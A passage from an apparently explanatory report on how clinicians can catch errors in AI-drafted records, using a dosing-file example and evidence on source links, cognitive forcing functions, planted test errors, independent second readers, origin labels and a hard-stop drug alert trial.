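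Four groups of scientists used SCILIRE in their own projects. The language model had no examples in the first round, but by the last round it could use the scientists' earlier corrections.

| Project | Values edited, first round | Values edited, last round | Minutes per paper, first round | Minutes per paper, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 30% | 20% | 6 | 7 |
| Environmental studies | 35% | 3% | 13 | 3 |
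| Biochemistry | 7% | 5% | 11 | 3 |
| Medical manufacturing | 12% | 25% | 6 | 9 |

Bölücü and colleagues write that edits and time both fell in three of the four projects, but their table shows this in only two. In those two, the drafts may have improved, or the scientists may have started to check them less carefully. Nobody measured how many errors the scientists missed. In separate tests against known answers, the drafts generally improved when the model received a corrected example, so better drafts probably explain at least part of the drop.

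A link also has to lead to the right place. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, used an ordinary text search to look for the origins of 18 figures in 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports. The search ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. The test is small, but it supports showing reviewers several passages, as SCILIRE does, rather than only the best match. The reviewer must still find the figure on the page and check that it belongs to the right year and unit.

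The speed of checking also matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* suggests this is because people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. Dr Marsh is more likely to play the recording if one click takes her to 6 min 14 s, though she would still hear only what the man said about his weight.

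### Judging before seeing the draft

Once Dr Marsh has seen "72 kg", her own estimate will tend to start from 72, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Huang and colleagues propose a protocol for accountants intended to avoid this. The accountant first records an independent estimate, then sees the AI's output with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and writes down a conclusion.

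They have not tested whether accountants judge better this way. They also warn that a mistaken first estimate can itself act as an anchor, and that compulsory checking can become a formality.

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's suggestions. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes three versions from an earlier experiment: people decide before they see the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or choose whether to see it. The 199 people in that experiment looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about a quarter of the time.

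When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, 27% with a forcing function, and 49% without AI. The forcing function therefore undid less than half of the harm from seeing a wrong suggestion. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, it did no better than showing the suggestion and explanation immediately.

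Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing functions in the study reduced bias from AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a task closer to reviewing an AI draft. They gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. The researchers then checked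 whether each participant's written feedback identified the error.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the "what if" group accepted the most. In pairwise comparisons, the difference between these two groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group with no exercise. So the experiment is better evidence for choosing the assumptions exercise over the "what if" exercise than for using either one instead of none.

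Participants still thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful. In the meal experiment, too, people did best when suggestions were wrong if they used the designs they liked and trusted least. A high usability score, like the one for source links, is therefore a poor predictor of how many errors reviewers will find.

For the dosing file, a question about assumptions could be as short as "Did anyone weigh him?" Dr Marsh's confirmation record already requires the basis of the weight and the date of weighing, so the question would add almost no work. A stronger version of judging first is to have a nurse weigh the man on arrival, before the scribe writes anything.

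### Planted errors

In airport security, software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a harmless bag, then shows the screener whether they spotted it. A clinic could do the same with AI drafts by occasionally replacing a patient's correct weight with a wrong one.

The software would have to keep the correct value, hide from the reviewer the mark that identifies the planted value, and block every action until it had restored the original. If Dr Marsh confirmed the planted weight, she would immediately get a message saying so.

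Planting errors mainly helps the clinic learn what share of errors its staff catch, but a precise estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers find 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. If they find 60 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. Most clinics would have to pool results across staff to get enough data, which would also make the exercise feel less like a trap for individuals.

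The planted errors need to resemble real ones. Everyone will notice a weight of 720 kg, so a high score on such errors would be falsely reassuring.

Planting errors in a patient's active file is dangerous because one software fault could send a false patient weight to the pharmacy. It seems safer to plant errors in copies of old files and mix these into the review queue, provided that nobody can order a drug from a copy. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors to measure detection, but did not test whether the practice keeps clinicians alert.

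### A second reader

Clinical trials have long used double data entry, in which two people type the same paper form separately and software flags any differences. The method works because the second person has not seen what the first typed. It catches typing errors, but if the form itself is wrong, both people will copy the mistake.

A nurse who weighs the man without looking at the screen is an independent reader in this sense, unlike a colleague who opens the dosing file and sees "72 kg, confirmed by Dr Marsh". The software could then compare the nurse's measurement with the weight on file, and someone would need to look only if they differed.

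Using two independent reviewers also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a set of files and another finds 10, and 8 of these are errors the first also found. The second reviewer therefore found two-thirds of the first one's errors. If she is equally good at finding the rest, her 10 errors are two-thirds of the total, so there are about 15. Together they found 14, so both missed about one.

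The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, as a false weight of 72 kg is.

A second reader roughly doubles the staff time, so few clinics could have one check every field. They could use one for the values where an error can cause the most harm, and for a random sample of other files to monitor quality.

### Fewer, better-chosen confirmations

If reviewers can check only a few items carefully, someone has to choose which ones. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, derive a rule for this choice. In its simplest form, for one item at a time, it is:

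value of asking a person = relevance² × unexplained variation

Unexplained variation is the variance in people's judgements of the item that can't be predicted from everything the AI supplied. Relevance is how strongly that unexplained part predicts the final outcome. A question is worthwhile only if both are high.

An AI scribe that always recorded weights 2 kg too high would be wrong about every patient, but fixed code could subtract the 2 kg, leaving no unexplained variation. A scribe that was usually exact but sometimes 20 kg off would leave much more for a person to resolve. The AI's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to where people should check.

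Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to predict each paper's average reviewer score. With human judgements on only three aspects and the AI's assessments of all ten, the average prediction error was within 0.013 of the error with all ten human judgements. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much the AI and the humans disagreed alone, worked substantially worse.

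A language model extracted the "human" judgements from existing reviews, and no reviewers took part in the test. The researchers say this probably makes the predictions look more accurate than they would be in practice. The rule also minimises average error, but a hospital cares more about rare fatal mistakes, so it should put extra weight on the fields where they could happen.

In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal without an experiment. An action would wait only for "load-bearing" premises to be settled, those whose truth determines what to do. The system would interrupt people mainly when their answer could change the action and would justify the interruption. The screen would then show the premise, any conflicting evidence, what would change if the premise were false, and one or two ways to settle the question.

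The dosing software can calculate how far off each input would have to be to change the dose. With the other inputs held fixed, the dose would halve if the man's true weight were below about 61.7 kg, his age above 80, or his creatinine above about 1.17 mg/dL. Which input Dr Marsh should check therefore depends mostly on how uncertain each one is. Code can check the age against his date of birth, and a laboratory measured the creatinine. The weight comes from one sentence that an AI scribe recorded, so checking it is the best use of Dr Marsh's attention.

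### The effect of an "AI-generated" label

Without an origin label, readers often can't tell whether a model produced a text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants did no better than chance at judging whether a language model had written a research abstract, a person had written it, or a model had edited a person's text. Only 3 of their 33 judgements about model-written abstracts were correct.

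Knowing that content came from an AI was clearly not enough for reviewers in two experiments to catch all its errors. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment believed the suggestions came from an AI product and still followed many of the wrong ones. Everyone in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues also knew they were reviewing AI output. Neither experiment had a group that did not know the origin, so they can't show whether knowing it helped.

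A clinic could measure a label's effect by planting errors in drafts, giving reviewers the same drafts with and without the label, and counting the errors they find. Some of the errors should be in unlabelled fields, because a label on the patient's weight, for example, may lead reviewers to trust the creatinine value more than they should.

The dosing file needs its origin tags even if they don't make reviewers more attentive, because the readiness check relies on them to determine what to block. A clinic can decide separately whether to display them prominently. The clinicians who tested source links liked having no permanent citation marks or confidence scores in the text, so a clinic might show a prominent tag only on the fields that need confirmation.

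### Alert fatigue and a trial that stopped early

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies of alerts and prompts for people who prescribe drugs. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' outcomes also reported a benefit to patients. In one of the exceptions, a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics, and infections after heart surgery then rose.

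Each additional alert adds to alert fatigue, in which doctors override important warnings along with trivial ones, as Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) note in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, attribute the modest results of earlier drug interaction alerts to clinicians' low response. A long list of fields to confirm could cause the same fatigue.

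One remedy is to make an alert impossible to ignore. Brian Strom's team tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals between August 2006 and February 2007. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, the "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The comparison group kept the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened.

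| | Nearly hard stop | Existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The block changed prescribing far more than the existing system did. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the block were treated late. Two had waited for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed.

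If clinicians with the block had behaved like those without it, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have ended without a reorder. The block therefore stopped roughly 85 more orders, and it delayed treatment for one patient for every 21 of them. Whether the benefit outweighs the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which can't be determined from these figures. The trial's main measure doesn't help either, because it counts an abandoned order as a success even when the patient needed the drug.

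The review board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that a comparison group would be unethical. The hospitals afterwards used a system in which a pharmacist calls when both drugs are ordered. About 300 patients a year still received both, sometimes for good reasons.

The readiness check is also a hard stop, but it has a weaker reason to block, because most unconfirmed weights are probably correct, while the interaction between the two drugs is a known danger. Staff should therefore be able to clear the block quickly by weighing the patient. A hospital should also record every delay from the first day, including those where the check worked as intended.

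### The dosing file, field by field

| Field | How to check it | What to show beside it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Code recalculates it from the date of birth | Nothing | Judgement |
| Creatinine | Code checks the unit, range and date, and compares it with earlier results. A person looks if the code finds a problem | The last result and its date | Evidence that laboratory-based alerts can improve prescribing. The limits are a judgement |
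| Weight | A person confirms it separately | The transcript line, a link to the recording, the last measured weight with its date, and "the dose halves below 61.7 kg" | Arithmetic for choosing this field. The display is a judgement |
| Clearance | Code recalculates it | Its three inputs | Judgement |
| History summary | A person confirms the facts that affect this drug, each in its own field | The supporting passages, up to three for each fact | Clinicians find source links easy to use. Their effect on error detection is unmeasured |
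| Dose | Code recalculates it and applies limits for the patient's kidney function | The weight | Evidence that dose alerts can improve prescribing |

The automatic dose check has the best evidence in the table, but it would not have protected this patient, because the full dose is correct for the recorded weight. If the record includes earlier weights, comparing them with this one might reveal the error.

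Under this plan, Dr Marsh confirms the weight and perhaps one or two facts from the history. The clinic can remove the need to confirm the weight by having a nurse weigh every patient on arrival and barring the scribe from writing weights. This takes perhaps a minute per patient, and nobody has to notice that an ordinary-looking number is wrong.
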